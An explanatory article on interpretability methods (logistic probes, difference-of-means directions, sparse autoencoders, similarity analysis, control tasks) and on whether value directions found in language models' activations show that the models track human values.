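# Whether a model's internal representations of human values show that it tracks those values

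## What would it mean for a model to track human values?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute which piece of text is likely to come next. Assistants like ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside these models, have found internal patterns that correspond to places, dates, the refusal of a request, and things people value, such as care, fairness and duty. Whether the patterns for values show that a model has picked up human values, or that it will act on them, depends on how the model computes, whose values are meant, and what "track" requires beyond a match between pattern and value.

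### From text to activations

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and look up a list of numbers for each. The list a model computes for a token at a given layer is called an *activation*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that an activation contains hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

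Each token's list then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), and every layer adds something to it. The running total is the *residual stream*. If $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update in two steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

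Attn is the attention step, which moves information between token positions. For each token, the model computes how relevant every earlier token is, then copies in information from the relevant ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time and combines what attention has brought there. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. Attention brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and the MLP turns the pair into a stronger signal for the landmark.

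After the last layer, $L$, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

LN rescales the activation, $W_U$ is a table of weights with one row per token, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

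Suppose the text so far is "The nurse sat up all night with the frightened". To give "child" or "patient" a high probability, it helps if the model's activations at the last position carry information about who is present and what kind of act is being described. If those activations differ in a regular way between texts about looking after someone and texts about neglect, researchers have a pattern to find. They usually look for a *direction*, a line through the space of activations along which a concept varies, rather than a single number. Elhage and colleagues explain that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weights that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual numbers in the residual stream need not mean anything.

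The weights come from training, which has two stages. The first produces a *base model*. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Nobody needs to label anything as kind or unjust at this stage, so whatever a base model contains about values comes from what people wrote, including sermons, court rulings and arguments in video comments. The second stage, *post-training*, shapes how the model answers. Developers train it on examples of good replies, collect people's comparisons between replies, and adjust the weights to favour the replies that people preferred. People's values can therefore enter the model through both the text and the ratings.

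A network trained only to predict can develop an internal representation of something outside it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a GPT-like model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed a representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation.

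It is harder to say what post-training adds on moral questions. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says early systems did so badly that even minimal moral competence looked hopeless, until developers began training models on instructions and good replies. The early models may have contained little useful moral knowledge, or they may have contained it but been unable to express it as an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the second possibility for a test of reasoning about other people's false beliefs, where a base model that cannot reply in the required format may still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to alternative continuations.

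### Whose values, and which ones

An experimenter can check a model's representation of an Othello board against the actual board, square by square. To check a representation of human values, the experimenter has to choose an *external standard*, the thing outside the model that the representation is supposed to match, and there are at least four candidates.

Survey answers are one possible standard for human values. The Moral Machine experiment, which *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* takes up, asked the public what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone will be hurt whichever way it goes. The standard is then the average opinion of whoever took part.

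Annotators' labels are the most convenient standard, because classifying activations requires labelled examples. Using them means comparing the model with the judgement of the people who did the labelling, under the instructions they had. Experts' labels have flaws too. MoReBench is a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote scoring rubrics, lists of the points a good analysis should cover. Zhu and Lazar (2026) found in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that 44% of those rubrics break the benchmark's own requirement of generality, and that rewriting them to meet it raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. A model that matched the original rubrics perfectly would also have matched these errors. Labels also hide disagreement. *Governing AI through character* uses the term "moral compression" for turning differing moral languages into a portable principle, label or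 score.

A third candidate is one person's preferences, meaning what a particular user picks or asks for. The fourth is what people would endorse on reflection, once they knew the facts and had heard the objections. This fits the word "values" best, but it has the least data, because no record exists of humanity's considered judgements. An experimenter who wants to study it has to use a stand-in and argue that the stand-in is close.

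The four can conflict within a single person. A man may tell a survey that honesty matters most to him, label a white lie about a birthday present as harmless, prefer the chatbot that flatters his poems, and on reflection wish it had not flattered them. A representation that fits one of these will not fit another. The wider debate over what AI systems should be aligned with has not settled the choice either. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) count five families of answers, including aggregating everyone's preferences, deriving principles from a fair process, and representing plural views without merging them.

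To decide which values to study, experimenters mostly borrow one of two lists from psychology. Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, sorts moral concerns into *moral foundations*: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Each has a characteristic violation, such as cruelty for care and betrayal for loyalty. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes MoralBench, a benchmark that applies the six-foundation version to language models.

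The other list is Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges these *Schwartz values* in a circle. People who hold one value strongly tend to hold its neighbours strongly too, while values on opposite sides conflict, as benevolence and power do. The theory covers what people want out of life in general, including pleasure and excitement, whereas the moral foundations cover what people judge right and wrong.

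Either list supplies a vocabulary but not yet a standard. "Loyalty" names a kind of concern, but not how much weight a group of people gives it. A model could have a good pattern for the concept that contains no information about that weight.

### Why good answers leave the question open

Asking a model moral questions may be simpler than examining its activations, and the answers are often good, but their quality depends a good deal on how one asks. Zhu and Lazar had models write rubrics for moral dilemmas, as the MoReBench philosophers had done. On 100 cases, the rubrics of three frontier models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of what the human rubrics contained, and those of four much smaller models covered 81.2% to 86.2%. When the small models answered the dilemmas in ordinary prose, they scored below 60% against the same human rubrics.

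In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguished *moral performance* from *moral competence*. As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) reports it, performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. High scores are therefore not enough to show competence. Haas and colleagues call this the *facsimile problem*, because nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer has the structure of the reasoning the answer appears to reflect. The model may be reproducing patterns from its training text, which already contains the well-known dilemmas and commentary on them.

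As a remedy, they propose a harder kind of test that uses unfamiliar cases and varies their details, some of which are morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but telling the lie on a Monday makes no difference.

Two studies of the same nine models, both from one research foundation, suggest how much tests of behaviour alone can reveal. Henselmans and colleagues took 200 ambiguous dilemmas and challenged each model's verdict with the critical questions that its own argument invited. Models that were only matching surface patterns should have failed to defend their verdicts, but average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the nine models also served as the judges, and humans reviewed cases where they disagreed about a failure. Libert and colleagues placed the nine models in three simulated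 jobs, wrote each scenario in five different wordings that kept every morally relevant fact, and ran each version 100 times. Rewording alone changed the rate of a given decision by more than 50 percentage points for eight of the nine models in at least one scenario, and the largest shift was 99 points. A model can evidently argue well for a verdict that it would have reversed under another wording.

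*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating the steps people take to think through a problem is itself a way of reasoning, because it can produce new information. That may well be right, but it leaves open which considerations led to a particular answer. A model's answers alone can't settle this because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models with identical inputs and outputs may implement radically different computations, one relying on features that generalise and the other on a brittle shortcut.

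### Tracking

A working thermometer *tracks* the temperature because the temperature causes its reading, so a different temperature would have produced a different reading. A thermometer stuck at 14 degrees doesn't track the temperature, even on a day when it happens to be 14 degrees out. On that day both thermometers are correct, and checking their readings would not reveal which one is broken. If there is a frost the next day, only the working thermometer's reading will fall.

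For a model to track the values of specified people, some internal state must match those values because they helped to shape it. If the people had valued other things, the state would have been different. Their values influence the model's weights through what they write and how they rate replies. Tracking does not require the model to change from day to day, and its weights normally stay fixed after training. A photograph of a street also stays the same when the street changes, but a different street would have produced a different photograph. Even an exact match between the model and a survey does not show that the model tracks people's values, because the match could occur without this dependence.

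Researchers often claim less than this. They could make four distinct claims, each stronger than the last, about a direction that separates texts about fair treatment from texts about unfair treatment.

1. The activations carry information about the value. Someone who saw only the numbers could tell, better than by guessing, whether a text describes fair treatment.
2. The model uses that information, so that changing the state changes what the model goes on to write. Freire and colleagues stress that information a researcher can decode need not play any such part. A shop's till stamps the time on every sale, and anyone can read the busy hours off the roll, though the till does nothing with them.
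3. The state is about the value and not about a *correlate*, a property that usually occurs together with it. Descriptions of fair treatment also tend to be calm and approving in tone, and a direction for approving tone would sort most of the texts correctly and affect the output too. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed criteria for when a state counts as a representation, one of which is that it can be wrong.
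4. The state depends on what people value. A model might have a state that really is about fairness and that would have been just the same whether people prized fairness or despised it.

Much interpretability research aims at the first two. Barez and colleagues define a feature, the field's usual unit of analysis, as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to its presence or expression. This definition is demanding by the field's standards, and many published directions have met only the predictive requirement. But a direction could pass the available tests for both requirements and still respond to courtesy rather than fairness. It could also respond to fairness itself but not to how much anyone cares about fairness.

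The claim that a model is guided by a value is separate from the other four, not a stronger version of them. A swindler knows what his victims value and uses that knowledge to cheat them. Similarly, a model needs some working representation of loyalty to write a villain's betrayal convincingly. Conversely, a speed limiter keeps a lorry to a safe speed without representing anybody's safety. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which makes it a matter of conduct. All four claims could be true of a model's representation of fairness, and the model might still overcharge a confused customer if instructed to.

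## How are value concepts read from a model's activations?

To find out whether a model's activations carry information about care, a researcher collects two sets of texts, one in which people look after each other and one in which they don't. The researcher runs the model on each text and saves its activations at a chosen layer. Every token has its own activation, so these have to be reduced to a single list of numbers for each text. Averaging over all the tokens dilutes a concept expressed in only one word, while keeping only the last token's activation misses any information the model hasn't carried forward to that token. The researcher then looks for a direction that separates the two sets.

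### Directions from labelled texts

The usual tool is a *logistic probe*. It multiplies each number in the activation $x$ by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the text is about caring. Training leaves the language model alone and changes only $w$ and $b$, so as to lower the average over all the texts of

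$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a caring text and 0 for a neutral one. This penalty is heavy when the probe is confident and wrong. After training, the list of weights $w$ is the direction, and texts left out of the training show whether the probe works on anything but its own examples.

The *difference of means* needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of the caring texts ($\mu^+$) and of the neutral ones ($\mu^-$), and subtracts:

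$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Either direction can then score a new text by *projection*, which measures how far the text's activation lies along the direction:

$$s(x) = \frac{\theta\cdot x}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

Imagine a model whose activations contain only two numbers, and four pairs of sentences with invented activations:

| Caring sentence | Activation | Score | Neutral partner | Activation | Score |
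|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He carried the old man's bags upstairs. | (4, 5) | 6.4 | He carried his own bags upstairs. | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| She sat up all night with her sick son. | (6, 4) | 6.8 | She sat up all night with her tax return. | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| They walked the lost child home. | (5, 6) | 7.8 | They walked the usual way home. | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| He brought soup to the widow next door. | (5, 5) | 7.0 | He brought soup back from the shop. | (2, 1) | 2.0 |

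The caring activations average (5, 5) and the neutral ones (2, 1), so the direction is the difference, (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, gives (0.6, 0.8). The first sentence therefore scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The caring sentences score 7 on average and the neutral ones 2, so a sensible cut-off is the midpoint, 4.5. A new sentence, "She took a colleague's shift so he could go to the funeral", has the activation (4, 3) and scores 4.8, just above the cut-off, so it is classified as caring.

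Suppose that the first number rises with care and the second with warm wording. "What a glorious golden evening!" might have the activation (1, 6). It would score 5.4, more than the funeral sentence, though it describes nobody looking after anybody. The direction partly measures warmth because the caring sentences were also the warmer ones. Pairing the sentences helps a little. As *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, subtraction cancels whatever the members of a pair share, so it removes the bags and the soup. The difference in warmth remains, and test sentences would not reveal the problem if the caring ones were again the warmer ones.

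The two methods usually give somewhat different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how models represent true and false statements, explains why. A logistic probe is trained to find the line that best separates the two sets of texts. That line may be tilted to cancel out another feature that varies among the texts, so the probe's direction can differ from the concept's. Multiplying $\theta$ by $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the matrix that records how the numbers vary together within each set, imitates this tilt. In the example, this changes the ratio of the direction's two numbers from 3:4 to 10:11, a turn of about five degrees. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) interprets one direction as the perpendicular to a boundary, which is useful for telling texts apart, and the other as the shift that moves an activation from "no" to "yes".

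Both methods assume that a single direction represents the whole concept. This assumption can fail even for a concept as simple as truth. *The Geometry of Truth* found that, in one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was almost at right angles to the direction for the same statements with "not" inserted. A probe for care trained on stories about families might likewise miss care between strangers.

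Researchers have also looked for value directions using hardly any labels. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) used pairs of everyday scenarios, such as a new toothbrush that feels soft and one that hurts the gums. An OpenAI model turned each scenario into a list of numbers. The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data varies most, to the differences between the paired lists. This direction identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7% of the time, and they needed labels only to decide which end of it meant "pleasant". BERT-large, an older language model trained on the labelled examples, reached 74.6%. Pleasantness evidently accounted for much of the difference between the OpenAI model's lists, at least for paired scenarios that differed in little else.

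### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe finds only the concept that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions from unlabelled activations, and the researcher looks afterwards for the ones that respond to a value. It rests on the *superposition hypothesis*, the idea that a model can represent more concepts than its activations have numbers, because each concept gets a direction and only a few are active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

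$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The first step turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, in which $f$ sets most entries to zero. Each entry is the strength of one *feature*, and each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The second step adds the active directions back together to rebuild the activation. Training lowers the average of

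$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

so the rebuilt activation should be close to the original, while the second term charges for every bit of feature strength used. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features, 32 for every number in the activation.

To find a feature for care, one can run the caring and the neutral texts through the first step and rank the features by the gap between their average strengths in the two sets. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) selects features this way. Someone then reads the texts that most activate the top features, or has a language model describe the features. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) remarks that not all the features found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet (up to 34 million) clearly correspond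 to concepts.

Researchers can't easily check whether the learned features are the model's own, because nobody knows which features a real model has. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others, as in real text. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and nearly all of those recovered were common ones, although the reconstructed activations accounted for 71% of the variation. The fourth design recovered 43%. Sanctity is a rarer subject than food or football, so an autoencoder could easily miss its direction.

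Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a real model while holding the directions or the firing patterns at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that retraining from a different random start reproduces only about 30% of the features. Kantamneni and colleagues added autoencoder probes to five ordinary methods and chose whichever looked best for each of 113 classification tasks. The autoencoder probes won 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. A feature labelled "care" is therefore best treated as a candidate and checked like any other direction.

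### Comparing similarities

Researchers can also skip directions and ask whether a model groups things as people do. Most people would say that returning a lost wallet is more like handing in a found phone than like picking a pocket, even though two of the three involve wallets. Representational similarity analysis makes this systematic. For every pair of texts $i$ and $j$, the researcher computes the cosine similarity of their activations,

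$$S_{ij}=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. People rate the same pairs. A Spearman correlation then compares the two rankings of the pairs, from most to least similar.

Comparing similarities between concepts avoids having to locate each concept in the activations, but it assumes that similarity behaves like distance. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's objection that human judgements of similarity break the rules of distance. A good match can also come from a property other than the one being studied. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) traced the agreement between language models and people's odd-one-out choices to concreteness, or whether a word names something one could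 touch. A middling match is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other, so *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) also split its participants into two groups and compared them.

A further limitation for values is that the comparison shows which concepts are related, but not which ones people or the model prefer. Similarities stay the same if all the representations are mirrored, so a model that represented cruelty exactly as people represent kindness, and the reverse, could have a perfect score.

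Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, found that human-like similarities help a program learn how people rate actions. They collected people's judgements of the similarity between 50 short descriptions of actions, along with ratings from 0 to 100 for ten qualities, including morality, fairness and loyalty. A simple learning program received one language model's similarities, learned the ratings by trying out 25 of the actions, and then had to choose well among the other 25. The closer a model's similarities were to people's, the better the program did on the new actions, with a correlation of 0.63 for morality and 0.35 for fairness. This pattern did not hold for difficulty, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find hard. During learning, the actions the program chose had an average morality rating of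 80 when it used human similarities, but 44 when it used only how similar the descriptions were in length. The program still had to get the ratings from people, because the similarities did not contain them.

### Six moral foundations in OLMo

Cosines can also compare directions with each other. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six logistic probes, one for each moral foundation including liberty, at every layer of two base models from the research institute Ai2. The models were OLMo-2 1B, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that passes each token through only 8 of 64 sub-networks per layer. Each foundation had 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral one of similar length, grammar and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences from hand-written examples, and automatic checks filtered them.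 For each foundation, training used 32 pairs and testing used the other 8.

The probes were nearly perfect in OLMo-2 1B, with none below 87.5% at any layer, although with 16 test sentences even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. High accuracy is possible whether the model distinguishes six concerns or has one general reaction to moral content. The cosines between the six probe directions would be near 1 if the model had one general reaction, and near 0 if the directions had nothing in common.

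The 15 pairs of moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26. Probes built the same way for six non-moral concepts, including sentiment, tense and topic, gave 0.013. OLMoE and the larger OLMo-2 7B gave similar results to the small model. The moral directions are therefore distinct but partly aligned.

The lean could have been a product of the method, since any loaded sentence differs from a bland one. Reblitz-Richardson showed that this happens when all the concepts share one set of neutral sentences, in which case non-moral concepts averaged 0.53. Pairing each sentence with its own counterpart removes the effect. It is less clear whether the common part is moral. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether six kinds of emotional content would overlap just as much. The comparison with non-moral concepts is also a little unfair, because tense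 and topic are unrelated, while care and fairness are both kinds of moral concern. Related non-moral concepts, such as six kinds of weather, might overlap too.

Moral Foundations Theory predicts two families of foundations. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups. At layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine was nearly the same within the families (0.265) as between them (0.260). Reblitz-Richardson compared the predicted split with every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such splits, so even if the predicted one had ranked first, the p-value (the chance of ranking at least that high if the families meant nothing) would have been 0.10, above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The actual p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, so the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth. The study found no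 sign of the families, but its test was too weak to rule them out.

The overlap between the directions appears early in training. Across saved versions of OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.06 before any training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. Since these are base models, the pattern must come from predicting text.

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to ease a dying patient's pain. About 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the other 88% as the model's representation of the conflict itself. This interpretation seems too strong, because style and noise could account for much of that 88%. The dilemmas were very short stories, unlike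 the plain statements used for the foundations, and each probe had only 16 training pairs.

### How certain is a direction?

Noise also affects the directions found for the foundations. Each of those probes had 2,048 weights and the constant $b$, but only 64 training sentences. The activations for 64 sentences span at most 64 dimensions, so the weights can vary in at least 1,984 other dimensions without changing any training sentence's score. Infinitely many directions therefore separate the training sentences perfectly, and the one a probe learns depends partly on its random starting weights and on which sentences are in the sample. Many of these directions may still classify new sentences accurately, but the angles between different probes' directions become unreliable. *Best of both worlds* (2021), a study of image classifiers, also suggests that concept directions become less consistent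 as the number of examples per dimension falls.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) explains that a *bootstrap* estimates how much a result would change with other data of the same kind. Here, that means drawing 32 pairs at random from the 32 training pairs, putting each back before the next draw, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. A typical sample contains about 20 different pairs. A new probe is then trained on the sample, and its direction is compared with the original by taking the cosine between them.

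Reblitz-Richardson did this 200 times for every foundation and layer, and called a direction stable if the average cosine exceeded 0.8. The averages ranged from 0.74 to 0.83 in the first six layers and from 0.79 to 0.85 in the other ten. A cosine of 0.8 means an angle of 37 degrees, while unrelated directions in so large a space would be almost 90 degrees apart, so the agreement is real but imperfect. Independent noise in two directions tends to pull their cosine towards zero, so it probably did not create the overlap of 0.26. But it could easily have hidden the small differences between pairs that the test for families relied on.

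A bootstrap only resamples the original data, and *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which studies models of chemistry, warns that a stable direction may still reflect a confound. New data provide a harder test. Reblitz-Richardson tried this on OLMo-2 7B, using 30 short scenarios that psychologists had validated with human respondents. The cosines between the new directions and the old ones for the same foundations ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. These are higher than chance would produce, but some of the similarity may come from a component that all moral directions share, and a cosine of 0.07 is too low to treat the two authority directions as the same. Part of the problem is that the new set had only five scenarios per foundation.

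### Matching the psychologists' maps

With more data per concept, some of the structure that psychologists describe appears. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) sampled 200 pairs of answers for each of 20 values, a finer division of Schwartz's ten, and used differences of means to compute a direction for each value in the base model Qwen3.5-9B. If the values sit evenly around a circle, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, and the directions for two values $k$ steps apart should have a cosine similarity of $\cos(18^\circ k)$. The correlation between predicted and measured similarities was 0.46 for these directions and 0.51 for directions found with sparse autoencoder features. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, the correlations were only 0.24 and 0.33.

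These matches are partial and less certain than they look. The p-value for the best result, less than $10^{-13}$, was calculated as if the 190 pairs of values were independent, but all the pairs come from just 20 directions. A single argument also often expresses several values, so neighbouring values on the circle may share training texts. When Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis using mostly examples with a single label, the correlations were weaker but did not disappear.

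They also found the families of moral foundations that were missing in OLMo, with directions about 0.10 more similar within families than between them. They used a revised theory that splits fairness into equality and proportionality and groups proportionality with the binding foundations, so the two results do not directly conflict. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports a geometry that agrees with human moral perception. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found that the ten Schwartz values form clusters consistent with the broader groups in Schwartz's theory.

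*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) found that values from the same Schwartz group had similar directions, but so did security and self-direction, which Schwartz's theory treats as opposed. In OLMo-2 1B, the direction for authority was almost as similar to the one for liberty (0.32) as to the one for loyalty (0.33). People who write about freedom often write about obedience too, so a direction found by contrasting text about either one with neutral text may reflect their shared subject.

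## When does a successful probe show more than a correlation?

A probe for care could classify 95 of 100 new texts correctly without showing that the model represents care. The probe may have learned to identify caring texts during its own training, using the model's representations as little more than a copy of the text. Or it may be detecting a correlate of care, such as a warm tone, a topic, a few keywords or strong emotion.

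### The text already holds the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put the first worry in mathematical form. They define what a probe measures as the *mutual information* between a property $T$ and an activation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before the activation is known, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the texts in a collection are caring, $H(T)$ is 1 bit, and an activation that shows with certainty whether a text is caring provides 1 bit of information.

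A model computes its activations $R$ from the text $S$ by fixed steps. Such steps can lose information about $T$ but can't add any (the data-processing inequality), so $I(T;S)\geq I(T;R)$. Different texts almost certainly produce different activations, so someone could in principle recover the text from the full set of activations. In that case the two quantities are equal, and the activations contain exactly as much information about care as the text does. The same is true of an untrained network with random weights, provided it gives every text different activations.

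A powerful enough probe could reconstruct the text from the model's representations and compute the property itself. Pimentel and colleagues consider this legitimate. They argue that, in terms of information, a probe learning the task is equivalent to a representation encoding the property, so researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. They accept that a perfect probe would then teach us about language but nothing about the model.

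Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues suggest that real probes measure something other than how much information a model's activations contain. They trained probes to label parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT, an early transformer, or fastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every context. BERT's activations should be at least as informative, since they contain both the word and its context. Yet in six of the languages, the probes did as well or slightly better with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, and conclude that the field needs a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

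Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer one, and explain the need for it with an encrypted document. The encrypted version has the same mutual information with the document's topic as the plain version, because mutual information allows unlimited work to break the code. Readers still prefer the plain version. Hewitt and colleagues therefore limit the work by fixing a family of probes $\mathcal V$, such as all logistic probes, and ask how low the uncertainty can go with the best probe in that family:

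$$H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E\big[-\log f[R](T)\big]$$

Here $f[R](T)$ is the probability that the probe $f$ gives to the correct label. The *usable information*, $H_{\mathcal V}(T)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)$, is how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. But processing can increase usable information when $\mathcal V$ contains only logistic probes. For example, a layer that gathers scattered clues about care into one direction makes care easier to read, although it adds no information that wasn't already in the text.

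This answers the objection, but it makes every result relative to the choice of $\mathcal V$. "The activations contain care" becomes "a weighted sum of the activations predicts care", which is a narrower claim that an experiment could show to be false.

### Random labels and simpler probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning rather than from the model's representations. In a *control task*, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. "Love" might get label 17 wherever it occurs, whether as a noun or a verb. Because the labels are random, the language model won't have learned them, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on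 the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tried this with part-of-speech labels and the first layer of ELMo, a language model from before transformers took over:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

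The big network gains a tenth of a point of accuracy on the real labels, but it could have memorised nearly all of them. Cutting it to 10 hidden units barely lowers that accuracy. Penalising large weights and using fewer training examples could also help, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, advise running probes of many sizes and watching for the point where accuracy keeps rising but selectivity starts to fall, because any improvement beyond that point may come from memorisation.

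Pimentel and colleagues question whether selectivity is the right measure. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, and they ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising well when memory is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The random labels depend on which word is present, and activations usually contain that information, so good performance on a control task may partly reflect the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids random labels by counting the bits needed to transmit the correct labels with the probe's help, including the bits needed to transmit the probe itself, so a more complicated probe scores better only if it saves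 more bits on the labels than it adds.

Value probes need a different version of the control task because they classify whole texts. Words recur between the training and test sets, but sentences rarely do, so no probe could predict random labels for new sentences better than chance. Yet a probe with far more weights than training sentences, like those for the moral foundations, can fit even random labels for those sentences perfectly. Accuracy on new sentences can't come from memorising the training sentences, though it could still come from memorising words.

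In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues take high selectivity, meaning that a probe does much better on real labels than on random ones, to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the target property. This inference is too strong for values. Suppose the real labels mark whether anyone in a text is looked after. A probe that detected only the text's tone would do well on those labels and badly on the random ones, which are unrelated to tone, so it would have high selectivity without detecting whether anyone is looked after.

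### What a layer adds to a baseline

A simpler comparison is with a baseline $B$, such as the model's input layer, which contains the separate words before the model has combined them. Most studies train one probe on the activation and another on the baseline, and subtract. Hewitt and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose a layer kept only the information that the separate words lack. A probe on that layer alone might do worse than a probe on the words, and the subtraction would suggest that the layer contributes nothing. Their *conditional probing* gives the baseline to both probes:

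$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;R])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

Perf is the probe's performance, and the square brackets mean that the probe receives the two lists of numbers joined end to end. Zeros replace the missing activation. The difference is what the activation contributes beyond the baseline, so a layer's score does not fall if the layer omits information that the words already supply.

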